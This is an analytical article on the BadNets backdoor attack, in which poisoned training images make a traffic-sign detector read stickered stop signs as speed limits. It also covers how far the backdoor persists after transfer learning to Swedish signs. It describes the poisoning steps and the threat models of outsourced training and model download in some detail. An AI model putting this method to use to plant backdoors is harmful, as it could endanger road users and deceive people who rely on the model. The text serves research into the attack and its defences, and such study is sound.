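# The stop-sign sticker backdoor in traffic-sign detectors, and whether it survives transfer learning

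## What is a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg at New York University trained a backdoor into a traffic-sign detector, which labelled most ordinary stop signs correctly but labelled stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs. They call a network with a trained-in backdoor a BadNet. Their paper, *BadNets*, also reports that the sticker still caused errors after they retrained the network on Swedish signs.

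Whether retraining removes a backdoor depends a good deal on which parts of the network respond to the trigger.

### From image to label

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. For an image task it takes in pixel values and returns one probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The computation runs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function:

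$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ denotes the outputs, or activations, of layer $i$. Training means finding the weights that bring the network's labels on a set of examples as close as possible to the true labels.

In the early layers of a convolutional network, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the layer below, and all the neurons in one channel share the same small block of weights, called a filter. In effect, the layer slides the filter across the image and records where it responds. Early filters tend to detect edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into larger shapes. The output is a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that record which shapes are in the image and where. Fully connected layers, whose neurons depend on all the outputs of the layer below, then turn these features into a label.

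Features of this kind are useful well beyond their original task, and transfer learning exploits that. A user adapts a network trained for one task to another by retraining some or all of its layers. A common method leaves the convolutional layers unchanged, or "frozen", and retrains only the fully connected ones, often in a few hours on a single graphics processor.

### Classifiers and detectors

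A classifier names the object in an image already cropped to that object. A car's camera captures a whole street scene, in which the sign is often very small, so a car needs a detector, a model that finds and names each object in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argues that a road-sign classifier has little practical use except as a component of a detector. A backdoor attack that works on cropped images may not work on a street scene, so evidence from classifiers may not apply to detectors.

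Gu and colleagues attacked a detector called Faster R-CNN. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, introduced the design, and a survey, *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026), still describes it as a leading choice where accuracy counts, autonomous driving included. It has three parts:

- Shared convolutional layers process the whole image once and produce the feature maps. The version in *BadNets* has five of them.
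- A region proposal network slides over those maps. At each position it considers nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, and computes for each a score for whether the box holds any object at all, along with corrections to the box's position and size.
- Fully connected layers take the features inside each proposed box, pool them into a grid of fixed size, and output either a type of sign or "not a traffic sign". They also adjust the box a last time.

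The shared layers process the image of a sticker on a stop sign along with the rest of the scene, and only the fully connected layers classify the object in the bounding box. To turn "stop" into "speed limit", an attacker needs shared layers that respond to the sticker and fully connected layers that map that response to the wrong label. A user who freezes the shared layers and retrains the rest keeps the attacker's features but discards the attacker's mapping, which causes much of the dispute over whether the backdoor "survives" transfer learning.

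### What the attacker wants

The attacker's main tool is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. In the stop-sign case, the poisoned examples were pictures of stop signs with a sticker pasted on and the label changed to "speed limit". Ordinary training on the mixed data then produces weights that fit both the clean and the poisoned examples.

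The attacker has to fit two functions, naming signs and checking for the sticker, into the weights of a single network. The user specifies the architecture, so extra parts would reveal the attack. Gu and colleagues rule out using two separate networks for this reason, but describe them as an intuition for how the backdoor behaves. In that picture, one network names the sign, the other checks for the sticker, and a final layer overrides the label when the sticker is there.

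They state the goal as two conditions. Write $F_{adv}$ for the network that the attacker delivers and $F_{hon}$ for the one that honest training would have produced. Let $P(x)=1$ when the image $x$ contains the trigger and $P(x)=0$ when it does not. The attacker wants

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{adv}, D_{valid}) \geq a^{*}$$

and, for every $x$ with $P(x)=1$,

$$\arg\max F_{adv}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{hon}(x).$$

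The top line is the user's condition for accepting the network. $D_{valid}$ is the validation set, the labelled images that the user holds back from training, $\mathcal{A}$ is accuracy on that set, and $a^{*}$ is the lowest accuracy the user will accept. The user might base $a^{*}$ on experience with the task, a simpler model trained in-house or a contract with the trainer. In the bottom line, an image with the trigger gets a label $l(x)$ that the attacker chose and that differs from the one an honestly trained network would give.

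A sticker hides part of the sign and can confuse even an honest network, so errors on stickered signs are evidence of a backdoor only to the extent that they exceed the errors an honest network makes on the same pictures. The condition "for every $x$" is an ideal, so in practice experimenters measure how often the attack works.

In a targeted attack the attacker fixes the wrong label in advance, as with stop to speed limit. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The difference affects how one measures success:

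| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly |
| Attack success rate | Share of inputs with the trigger that get the label the attacker wanted |
| Accuracy on triggered inputs | Share of inputs with the trigger that still get their true label; the usual measure for an untargeted attack, where a low figure means success |

These figures are easy to misread. In some experiments, Gu and colleagues measure "error" on triggered images against the attacker's labels, so an error near zero means the attack nearly always worked. Researchers also normally score detectors on the label and the placement of the box together, whereas *BadNets* reports plain accuracy for each class of sign.

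### Why a validation set does not reveal it

Validation accuracy is an average over the images in the validation set, so if none of them contains the trigger, it doesn't measure how the network handles triggered images. Two networks that agree on every clean image would then get the same score, even if one of them mislabels every stop sign with the sticker. If one validation image in a thousand did contain the sticker, a backdoor that always worked would still lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

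In an experiment on handwritten digits, error rates on clean images did not reveal which networks had a backdoor. The expanded journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, describes 90 attacks, each of which made a network misread one particular digit as another whenever a single bright pixel appeared in the corner of the image. On clean images, the backdoored networks had error rates between 0.45 and 0.67 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the network without a backdoor. On images with the pixel, they failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09 per cent of the time.

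A user who knew the trigger could test for it, but the attacker chooses the trigger and keeps it secret, and the number of possible stickers is enormous. The attacker also doesn't need to see the user's validation images, because a network that does well on ordinary signs will do well on those too.

### Two ways for a bad network to reach a user

In what Gu and colleagues call the outsourced training attack, a user who lacks the computing power to train a network pays someone else to do it. The user sends the training data and a description of the architecture, and gets back a set of weights. A malicious trainer can poison the data, change settings such as the learning rate, or write weights in by hand, as long as the network has the specified shape and reaches the user's target accuracy $a^{*}$. Earlier work on poisoning usually assumed a weaker attacker, who could insert some share of the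 training examples but had no control over the training procedure.

In the transfer learning attack, the user downloads a trained network from a public repository and adapts it to a related task with private, clean data. The attack is harder because the attacker has no part in this retraining. The journal version lists three requirements for the attack: the downloaded network must score well on its original task, the adapted network must score well on the new task, and the adapted network must label inputs containing the trigger differently than a network adapted from an honestly trained one would.

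This last requirement is only that the label be *different*. The new task usually has different classes, so it may have no "speed limit" output for the sticker to select. A backdoor therefore counts as having survived even if the sticker no longer switches one chosen label to another and only makes errors more likely. The Swedish experiment tested survival in this weaker sense, since it measured a loss of accuracy.

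The download route was realistic at the time. Gu, Liu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular repository, and found that 20 of the 27 models with a description page on GitHub were listed without a checksum. A checksum is a short code that lets users verify that a file is the one its maker published. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments below it mentioned the mismatch.

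### How this differs from an adversarial sticker

Stickers can also fool a model with which nobody has tampered. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, started from honestly trained sign classifiers and computed stickers to suit them. Their algorithm looks for a pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda \|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^{*}\big).$$

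The mask $M$ confines the pattern to patches that resemble graffiti, and the first term keeps the pattern small. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term measures how far the classifier $f$ is from giving the attacker's label $y^{*}$, averaged over pictures of the sign from many distances and angles. The transformation $T_i$ shifts the pattern to match each view. The attacker needs the classifier's weights, or a close copy of the classifier, to solve this optimisation problem.

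Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. Their definition of attack success rate is stricter than the one in the table above. An image counts only if the classifier labelled the same sign correctly from the same distance and angle without the stickers. This excludes errors that the stickers did not cause.

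They also cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped more loosely and at random, their US classifier still gave 70 per cent of the images the chosen label and 90 per cent some wrong label. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, including Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos and found that both detected the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. They suspected that a detector's boxes, which never line up exactly with the object, disrupt a finely tuned pattern. But Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their algorithm fooled the detector YOLO, and a 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, cites an attack on Faster R-CNN.

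Unlike an adversarial attack, which fits a pattern to a finished model, a backdoor attack starts with a chosen sticker and alters the model to respond to it. The sticker can be as ordinary as a yellow Post-it note. Its pattern needs no optimisation, and poisoned training images can show it at many sizes, so the network learns to handle variation that can make an adversarial pattern fail. The attacker needs access to the training process or to the file that the user downloads, and someone must still put the sticker on the sign. Security researchers call interference with training a causative attack, and manipulation of the inputs to a finished model an exploratory one.

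Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone finds a way to prevent adversarial examples. They regard an adversarial example as a bug in a model that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor relies on a network's ability to recognise a feature of the input and respond to it, and fixing the bug would leave that ability intact. The argument seems right, but it doesn't establish whether other defences can find the trigger.

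### The road-sign data

Three image collections recur in the experiments. The American one is UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, which has 7,855 annotated signs of 47 types on 6,610 frames. *Traffic Sign Detection for U.S. Roads* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2014) added 1,445 images. Gu and colleagues cite that paper for their US data and use the same three broad classes (stop, speed limit and warning), but they report 8,612 images, about 550 more than the two sets combined, and do not explain the difference.

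Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset* has more than 20,000 frames from over 350 kilometres of Swedish highways and city roads. *BadNets* sorts the dataset's signs into five categories. The images in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), by contrast, are already cropped. Ruhr University Bochum's *GTSRB Dataset* page describes more than 50,000 images in over 40 classes, each showing a single sign with a narrow border. A backdoor experiment on GTSRB alone therefore tests a classifier, but not the step of finding the sign in a street scene.

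## How was the stop-sign backdoor built, and how well did it work?

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg posted *BadNets* as a preprint in August 2017, and the press soon covered it. NYU's *Even Artificial Neural Networks Can Have Exploitable ‘Backdoors’* (2017), a notice dated 25 August, quotes Dolan-Gavitt: "it seems that no one is thinking about this issue". Quartz's *Researchers built an invisible back door to hack AI's decisions* correctly described the paper as not yet peer-reviewed. Later that year the three researchers presented a four-page version at a workshop on machine-learning security at the NIPS conference on neural networks. The workshop had no formal proceedings. The journal *IEEE Access* published an expanded version in 2019, with Kang Liu as a fourth author.

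The versions overlap heavily. The workshop paper covers a single trigger, a yellow square. Gu and colleagues say the journal version adds fuller experiments on digits and road signs, but its main road-sign results were not new in 2019. Quartz had already reported on all three triggers and given the best one's success rate as 94.2 per cent, the same figure as in the journal version. The evidence on American stop signs therefore comes from one set of experiments done in 2017, plus a rerun that the researchers published with their code.

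### A trial run on handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in all the ordinary images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor. Besides the 90 attacks on single digits, they tried an "all-to-all" attack, in which the trigger makes the network label every digit as the next one up. They copied randomly chosen training images, gave the copies the trigger and a wrong label, and trained on the originals and copies together. In some runs they had to change the step size or batch size before the training error settled, which a malicious trainer is free to do. The all-to-all network gave the attacker's label for all but 0.56 per cent of the triggered images. Its error on clean images was 0.48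 per cent, slightly below the 0.50 per cent of the network trained without the backdoor. The attack still worked when only 10 per cent of the training images were poisoned. Larger shares made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error on clean images.

### Poisoning the road-sign images

A handwritten digit fills its image, and the bright pixel is always in the same corner. A road sign can be anywhere in a street scene and at almost any size, and a sticker on the sign varies with it. Gu and colleagues used the dataset's own annotations to handle this. Each of their 8,612 US images comes with a label and a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the sign is. For each image they wanted to poison, they

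1. used the box to find the position and size of the sign,
2. scaled a picture of the sticker in proportion to the box, so that it was roughly as large on the sign as a Post-it note would be,
3. pasted it digitally at the foot of the sign, and
4. changed the label to the one they wanted the network to give.

The bounding boxes do not record the sign's angle, so the researchers could not tilt the sticker to match. Even on a sign photographed from the side, the sticker faced the camera directly. All the stickers in the training data were flat digital patches pasted on this way.

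In the workshop version, Gu and colleagues write that they pasted the yellow square onto every stop sign in the training images. The journal version refers only to the images they "wished to poison" and doesn't give a share for road signs. If they also kept the original pictures, as they did with the digits, about half of the stop signs in the training data had a sticker. An attacker who runs the whole training process could poison that large a share, but the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work for someone who could slip only a few pictures into another person's dataset.

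A stop sign and its poisoned copy are identical apart from the sticker, but the original is labeled "stop" and the copy "speed limit". The network can fit both labels only if its output depends on the sticker.

The researchers left the detector's architecture unchanged, with its two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each. They used three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. For each trigger, they trained two backdoored networks. In the first, the sticker turns "stop" into "speed limit", a targeted attack they call "single target". In the second, it turns the label of any sign into a randomly chosen wrong one, an untargeted attack they call "random target". They published accuracy figures for four of the six networks: all three single-target networks and the random-target network with the yellow square.

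Poisoning the dataset takes little work with the published code. In their notes to the code, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg describe a single script that does it, which the user runs with the argument "targeted" or "random". Training then starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the American sign detector in that code is itself a product of transfer learning. An attacker who works this way doesn't need a new architecture or the computing power to train a vision network from scratch.

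### Stop signs labelled as speed limits

The researchers compared each backdoored network with a baseline, the same detector trained honestly on clean images. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs labelled correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs labelled correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
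| Clean warning signs labelled correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The last row is the attack success rate, which exceeds 90 per cent for every trigger. That may be about as high as this detector allows, since even the network without the backdoor correctly labels only nine clean stop signs in ten. With the yellow square, the backdoored network labelled stickered stop signs "speed limit" slightly more often than it labelled ordinary stop signs "stop". The detector would probably have missed or mislabelled some of the signs on which the attack failed anyway, for instance because they were far away, but this is a guess because the researchers don't break down the failures.

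The actual detector was less reliable than the car in Quartz's illustration of the attack, which identifies a stop sign correctly "every single time" until a Post-it note appears on it. The detector backdoored with a yellow square as its trigger got about one in eight stop signs wrong even when the square was absent, compared with about one in ten for the detector without the backdoor.

The last row lacks a figure for the honest network, but the notes to the code include one. Gu and colleagues retrained the networks with a slightly different implementation and split between training and test images. The honest network labelled fewer than 1.5 per cent of the stickered stop signs "speed limit", while the backdoored networks gave that label to 90.9 per cent (yellow square), 91.9 per cent (bomb) and 92.1 per cent (flower). The backdoor therefore accounts for at least about 89 percentage points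 of the success rate. This comparison is the best evidence that the targeted attack worked as described, but it is missing from both published versions of the paper.

Quartz reported that the bomb was the most effective trigger, which was correct for the original table, but in the rerun the flower is ahead by 0.2 percentage points. Differences this small probably mean nothing. Each figure comes from one trained network, and the tables omit the number of test signs, so readers cannot compute a margin of error. All three triggers worked despite looking quite different, which supports the researchers' claim that the attacker can choose the sticker freely.

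The experiment leaves open how specific the backdoor is. The researchers tested the single-target networks on stickered stop signs, but they give no results for stickered warning or speed-limit signs. If they poisoned only stop signs, as the workshop version describes, the training data had no examples of a warning sign with a yellow square. The network might have learned "a stop sign with a yellow square is a speed limit" or "anything with a yellow square is a speed limit", since both rules fit the poisoned data equally well. The difference might not matter to an attacker, but it would matter to someone trying to find the backdoor, because the broader rule gives more chances to trigger it by accident.

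### What the backdoor cost on ordinary signs

In the journal version, Gu and colleagues write that the yellow-sticker backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 1 per cent. Their averages support this, showing a drop of 0.7 percentage points. The network with the flower trigger did slightly better on clean images than the network without a backdoor, but the one with the bomb trigger lost 2.9 points.

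Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs also fell much more than the averages show, from 88.3 per cent to 82.9 per cent with the yellow square and to 76.3 per cent with the bomb. With the yellow square and the flower, gains of about two points on warning signs offset much of the loss in the averages, which evidently give warning signs more weight than the other two classes. Weights of roughly 30 per cent for stop signs, 23 per cent for speed-limit signs and 47 per cent for warning signs reproduce the published averages closely, presumably because the test images contain the signs in about those proportions. If all three classes counted equally, average accuracy would fall by 1.7 points with the yellow square, 4.3 with the bomb and 0.4 with the flower.

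A user deciding whether to accept the network could easily spot the 12-point drop if they had an honestly trained copy to compare it with. The drop is in accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class into which the attacker moved the stickered stop signs. But someone who pays others to train a detector usually has no such copy, and without one, 76 per cent accuracy could just as well mean that speed-limit signs are hard to recognise.

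It would be tempting to conclude that the backdoor damages the speed-limit class, but the rerun doesn't support this:

| Clean signs labelled correctly in the rerun (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.1 | 86.8 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| Speed limit | 83.3 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Warning | 91.8 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.4 |

In this replication, the network with the bomb backdoor was slightly more accurate on speed-limit signs than the clean network, at 84.1 per cent against 83.3 per cent. The clean network scored five points lower on these signs than in the paper, because of a slightly different implementation and a new division of the images. That difference is nearly as large as the 5.4 points by which the yellow square appeared to reduce accuracy in the original table. The bomb's twelve-point loss in that table was larger, but it did not recur.

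The rerun gives weaker support to the claim about the yellow square. With that trigger, accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 2.3 percentage points in each of the three classes, so the average loss exceeds one point however one weights them. For the bomb, the average change is now well under a point. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that the backdoor reduces accuracy on clean signs only slightly, perhaps by a point or two, and that single training runs are too noisy to show which trigger reduces it most. A loss of this size is still small enough for the attacker, because a user with a target accuracy of, say, 85 per cent would have accepted every one of these networks.

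### Any wrong label, and the effect of the sticker itself

In the random-target attack, the researchers gave each poisoned sign a wrong label picked at random. With three classes, each sign has two possible wrong labels, and nothing in the image predicts which one it was given. A network trained on these signs does best by giving the true label a probability near zero and splitting the rest about equally between the other two. The attacker can therefore make correct answers very rare but cannot control which error occurs.

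The published test of this attack used the yellow square. It includes the honest network's accuracy on stickered signs, the control that the single-target table lacks:

| Accuracy (%) | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest network, clean signs | 87.8 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Honest network, stickered signs | 81.3 | 72.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 |
| Backdoored network, clean signs | 87.8 | 83.2 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
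| Backdoored network, stickered signs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The sticker alone lowered the honest network's accuracy from 90.0 to 82.0 per cent, while the backdoored network got only 1.3 per cent of the stickered signs right. So of the 88.7-point gap between the honest network's accuracy on clean signs and the backdoored network's accuracy on stickered ones, about 8 points are due to the sticker itself and about 81 to the backdoor. The backdoor's effect is large enough to be clear without careful statistics, but the sticker's 8 points would matter a great deal if the total drop were smaller.

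With the sticker added, the honest network lost 15.7 points on speed-limit signs but only 3.8 on warning signs. American warning signs are mostly yellow, so a yellow square may hide less of what the detector relies on, while on a white speed-limit sign it may cover part of the number. The researchers do not discuss the difference.

The random-target attack lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points, more than any of the single-target attacks, though BadNets calls the loss marginal. A larger loss is plausible because this attack changes the labels of all three classes and gives the network contradictory examples to fit. BadNets also states that the network assigned more than 98 per cent of the stickered signs to one of the other two classes, but its table gives only the share labelled correctly. A detector can also miss a sign entirely, and the published figures do not separate missed signs from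 mislabelled ones. The two errors may have different consequences for a car.

This table probably misprints the honest network's accuracy on clean stop signs. It gives 87.8 per cent, while the single-target table gives 89.7, although the network's other clean figures, including the average, are the same in both. With the weights that reproduce the other averages, 89.7 gives the published average of 90.0 and 87.8 gives about 89.4. The number 87.8 also appears two rows down for the backdoored network, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. The sticker alone lowered the honest network's accuracy on stop signs by 8.4 points if 89.7 is correct and by 6.5 if 87.8 is, but the difference doesn't change any conclusion.

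### One photograph of a real stop sign

All of these figures come from test images whose stickers were pasted in digitally, in the same way as in the training images. A network might therefore have learned to recognise some trace of the editing, such as a perfectly even yellow or an unnaturally sharp edge, that a real paper sticker would lack.

To test the attack on a real object, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence, but the published result is for only one photograph.

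The photograph shows that the attack can work outside an image editor. The note in it was real paper, and the network still gave the attacker's label. If the backdoor had depended entirely on traces of digital editing, the test should have failed. The journal version presents this as the first physical demonstration of a backdoor attack on traffic-sign detection.

One successful photograph cannot establish how often the attack works, because a sticker that fools the network in only a third of pictures would still produce one quite often. By the usual 95 per cent standard, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. The "95 per cent confidence" in the result is instead the score that the network computed for the label "speed limit" in that picture, and it doesn't mean that the attack would succeed in 95 pictures out of 100.

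The researchers also don't report how the backdoored network labelled the same sign without the note, or how the honest network labelled the sign with it. Either control would have helped to rule out an ordinary error, since the network backdoored with the yellow square mislabelled about 12 per cent of clean stop signs. An ordinary error seems unlikely, given how rarely the honest network labelled stickered stop signs "speed limit" in the rerun, but that comparison again used pasted stickers. Eykholt and colleagues, by contrast, counted a picture of an altered sign only if the classifier had correctly labelled the unaltered sign from the same distance and angle.

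A single picture also shows the sign from only one distance and angle, and in one kind of light. A moving car's camera records many frames of a sign as the car approaches, and a system that combines several frames may recover from an error in one. Later researchers tested backdoors on physical signs under more varied conditions.

The paper's summaries do not clearly distinguish the digitally pasted stickers from the real one. In the journal version's list of contributions, Gu and colleagues write that the networks mislabel stop signs "with a yellow Post-it note attached to them" more than 90 per cent of the time, but that rate comes from tests with digital squares. The conclusion describes the attack as reliable on real-world "images", although the paper reports only one success with a real sticker. Quartz similarly listed the three triggers as a Post-it note and two stickers, though the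 bomb and the flower existed only as pictures pasted onto other pictures.

### Where the network responds to the sticker

The researchers also examined how the networks recognise the trigger. In the digit networks, some of the 16 filters in the first layer appeared to respond specifically to the bright pixel or the pattern. A single small filter can easily match a trigger that always has the same size and position.

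They found no such filters in the road-sign networks. They attribute this partly to the signs, and therefore the stickers, appearing at different sizes and angles. The point about size is convincing, but the one about angles is weaker because they had not tilted the pasted stickers to match the signs. They suggest that the network may instead build up a detector for the sticker over several layers, as it does for other shapes.

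The last shared convolutional layer did contain a clear signal. In the journal version, the researchers computed the difference between this layer's average activations on clean images and on stickered images for the random-target network. Three distinct groups of neurons had high activations for stickered signs, while the activations of the other neurons hardly changed.

A small part of this layer seems to be dedicated to the sticker. If the sticker changes the label, it must also change the activations in this layer, because the fully connected layers receive information about the image only through it. But the researchers could not have known in advance that the response would be so concentrated. It could have been spread over the whole layer and mixed with the features that identify the signs.

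A clean network might also have neurons that respond to a yellow square, because yellow squares are visible objects. The workshop version weakens this objection, because in it Gu and colleagues compared the backdoored network with a clean one and again found three groups. Together, the two comparisons make it likely that the poisoned training produced these neurons.

Gu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the neurons are active "if and only if" the sticker is in the image. Average activations cannot establish this, because a neuron with a high average over stickered images may still be inactive for some of them, and one with a low average over clean images may occasionally respond to something else small and yellow. A difference in activation also does not prove that the neurons cause the wrong label. Testing that requires changing the neurons and checking whether the labels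 change. Gu and colleagues did something similar when they amplified the neurons in their Swedish experiment, and later work on defences tried the opposite, removing neurons that stay inactive on clean images.

Because these neurons are in the shared convolutional layers, a user who freezes those layers during transfer learning keeps them intact.

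## What survived when the network was retrained on Swedish signs?

To test whether the sticker would still cause errors after transfer learning, Gu and colleagues did what a user would do and retrained one of their backdoored American detectors on the Swedish dataset. They used no poisoned images in the retraining.

### How they adapted the network

They followed a recipe that several tutorials of the time recommended. The user

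1. keeps the convolutional layers of the American network unchanged,
2. widens the output layer from three classes to five, because the Swedish data has five categories (information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other), and
3. retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs.

This erases the attacker's mapping from features to labels but leaves the neurons that respond to the sticker.

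As a control, the researchers retrained an American network that had no backdoor in the same way. They would consider the attack successful if the backdoored network did about as well as the control on clean Swedish signs but badly on stickered ones, though they set no threshold for "badly". The control was also a way to measure the errors that the sticker causes without a backdoor.

### What the sticker did to Swedish signs

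The table below gives the published accuracies in per cent. The losses are differences between these accuracies, in percentage points, and the last column is the backdoored network's loss minus the honest network's.

| | Honest, clean | Honest, sticker | Loss | Backdoored, clean | Backdoored, sticker | Loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5 | 71.9 | −2.4 | 74.0 | 62.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 |
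| Mandatory | 55.3 | 50.5 | 4.8 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 22.3 | 17.5 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.4 | 4.3 | 85.8 | 77.5 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Warning | 68.1 | 50.8 | 17.3 | 63.5 | 40.9 | 22.6 | 5.3 |
| Other | 59.3 | 56.9 | 2.4 | 61.4 | 44.2 | 17.2 | 14.8 |
| Average | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 | 10.8 |

Adding the sticker lowered the backdoored network's average accuracy by 13.3 points and the honestly trained network's by 2.5. The 10.8-point difference is the best estimate of the backdoor's effect, roughly one extra error for every nine stickered signs. On clean signs, the backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the honestly trained one, so a user checking its accuracy would have had no reason to reject it.

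The effect is real on these figures, but it is a small remnant of the American attack. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, a later paper on defences, define the success rate of an untargeted attack as

$$1 - \frac{A_{backdoor}}{A_{clean}},$$

where $A_{backdoor}$ is accuracy on inputs with the trigger and $A_{clean}$ is accuracy on inputs without it. By this measure the random-target attack on American signs had a success rate of 98.5 per cent. The Swedish network's rate is 17.8 per cent, and the honest Swedish network, which has no backdoor at all, scores 3.4.

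The result also falls well short of the attacker's goal as Gu and colleagues define it, which is for the adapted network to label *every* input with the trigger differently from the honest one. The honest network labelled 70.2 per cent of the stickered signs correctly, and the backdoored one 61.6 per cent. If both averages cover the same signs, equally weighted, the two networks must have given the same, correct label to at least 31.8 per cent of them.

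The averages in the bottom row differ from the plain means of the five classes, presumably because they weight each class by its number of test signs. If so, warning signs can make up at most about 15 per cent of the total. Weighting the classes equally raises the honest network's loss to 5.3 points and the backdoored network's to 16.4, but the difference between them, 11.1 points, hardly changes.

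### How much the class figures can bear

The difference between the backdoored network's loss and the clean network's loss varies a lot between classes. On warning signs, the backdoored network lost 22.6 points, the largest loss in the table, but the clean network lost 17.3, so about three quarters of that loss would probably have occurred without any backdoor. On mandatory signs, the backdoored network lost 22.3 points and the clean network lost 4.8, so the backdoor appears to have done the most damage there.

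The evidence for that ranking is weak, though. The backdoored network scored 69.0 per cent on clean mandatory signs and the control scored 55.3, but on stickered mandatory signs the two were only 3.8 points apart. Most of the 17.5-point excess therefore comes from the backdoored network's higher score on clean signs. There is no obvious reason why a backdoor should make clean mandatory signs easier to recognise, so the 13.7-point difference looks like ordinary variation between two training runs.

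Comparing the two networks on stickered signs alone ranks the classes differently. The backdoored network is behind by 12.7 points on "other" signs, 9.9 on warning signs, 9.5 on information signs, 7.9 on prohibitory signs and 3.8 on mandatory signs, which ranked first by excess loss. The average gap is 8.6 points, compared with an average excess loss of 10.8. The backdoored network does worse in every class by both methods, but neither method shows which Swedish signs were most at risk.

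The honest network's heavy loss on Swedish warning signs is odd, because warning signs were the class where it lost least in the American results. Colour is unlikely to explain the difference, since warning signs are mostly yellow in both countries. Shape may be a better explanation. American warning signs are diamonds that narrow to a corner at the bottom, while Swedish ones are triangles with a wide base, so a sticker at the bottom would cover more of the triangle. The researchers do not discuss this or say where they put the sticker on the Swedish signs.

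The published results cover one adapted network of each kind and include neither error bars nor the number of test signs. If there were only 500 test signs, the margin of sampling error on the 10.8-point excess would be about 8 points either way, treating the four accuracies as independent. The true margin would be narrower, because each network presumably labelled the same signs with and without the sticker. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but variation between training runs is harder to rule out from this table.

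### No Swedish class means "stop" or "speed limit"

The Swedish network's five labels did not include "stop" or "speed limit", so the experiment could not test whether the sticker would still cause stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs.

The researchers might have been able to measure a weaker trace of the switch. If the five categories follow the European sign convention, a speed limit counts as a prohibitory sign and a stop sign does not. They could have counted how many stickered stop signs the network labelled "prohibitory", but they published no such count. Their table gives only the share of signs in each class that the network labelled correctly.

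The error that persisted was therefore untargeted. The sticker did not push every affected sign into the same class. If it had, stickered signs that truly belonged to that class would have kept their correct label, but the backdoored network lost at least 8.3 points of accuracy on each of the five classes. A tendency towards one class remains possible, particularly towards "prohibitory", where the backdoored network's loss exceeded the honest network's by only 4.0 points.

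One would expect this kind of retraining to result in untargeted errors. The new fully connected layers learned from clean signs, on which the neurons that respond to the sticker are mostly inactive. A sticker on a Swedish sign activates those neurons and produces a combination of features that was absent from the training data, so the attacker cannot control which label the network outputs.

Nor is it clear that the researchers adapted the stop-to-speed-limit network at all. They had trained six backdoored American networks, and they do not say which one they used. The preprint and the journal version both point to a random-target network:

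- To show that the sticker-responsive neurons are still active in the Swedish network, Gu and colleagues refer back to a plot of the same neurons in the American network. The caption of that plot identifies it as the random-target one.
- In a follow-up experiment they amplified the neurons from that plot. The row of results without amplification has exactly the accuracies of the main Swedish experiment, 74.9 and 61.6 per cent, so both experiments almost certainly started from the same network.

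The workshop version suggests instead that the retrained network was the one that reads stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues describe only that attack there, report three groups of neurons in that network that respond to stickers, and say they will use this finding to strengthen the transfer attack. The random-target network still seems more likely because the two longer versions are more explicit, but this is an inference. If it is correct, the sticker was probably the yellow square, the only trigger for which they published random-target results.

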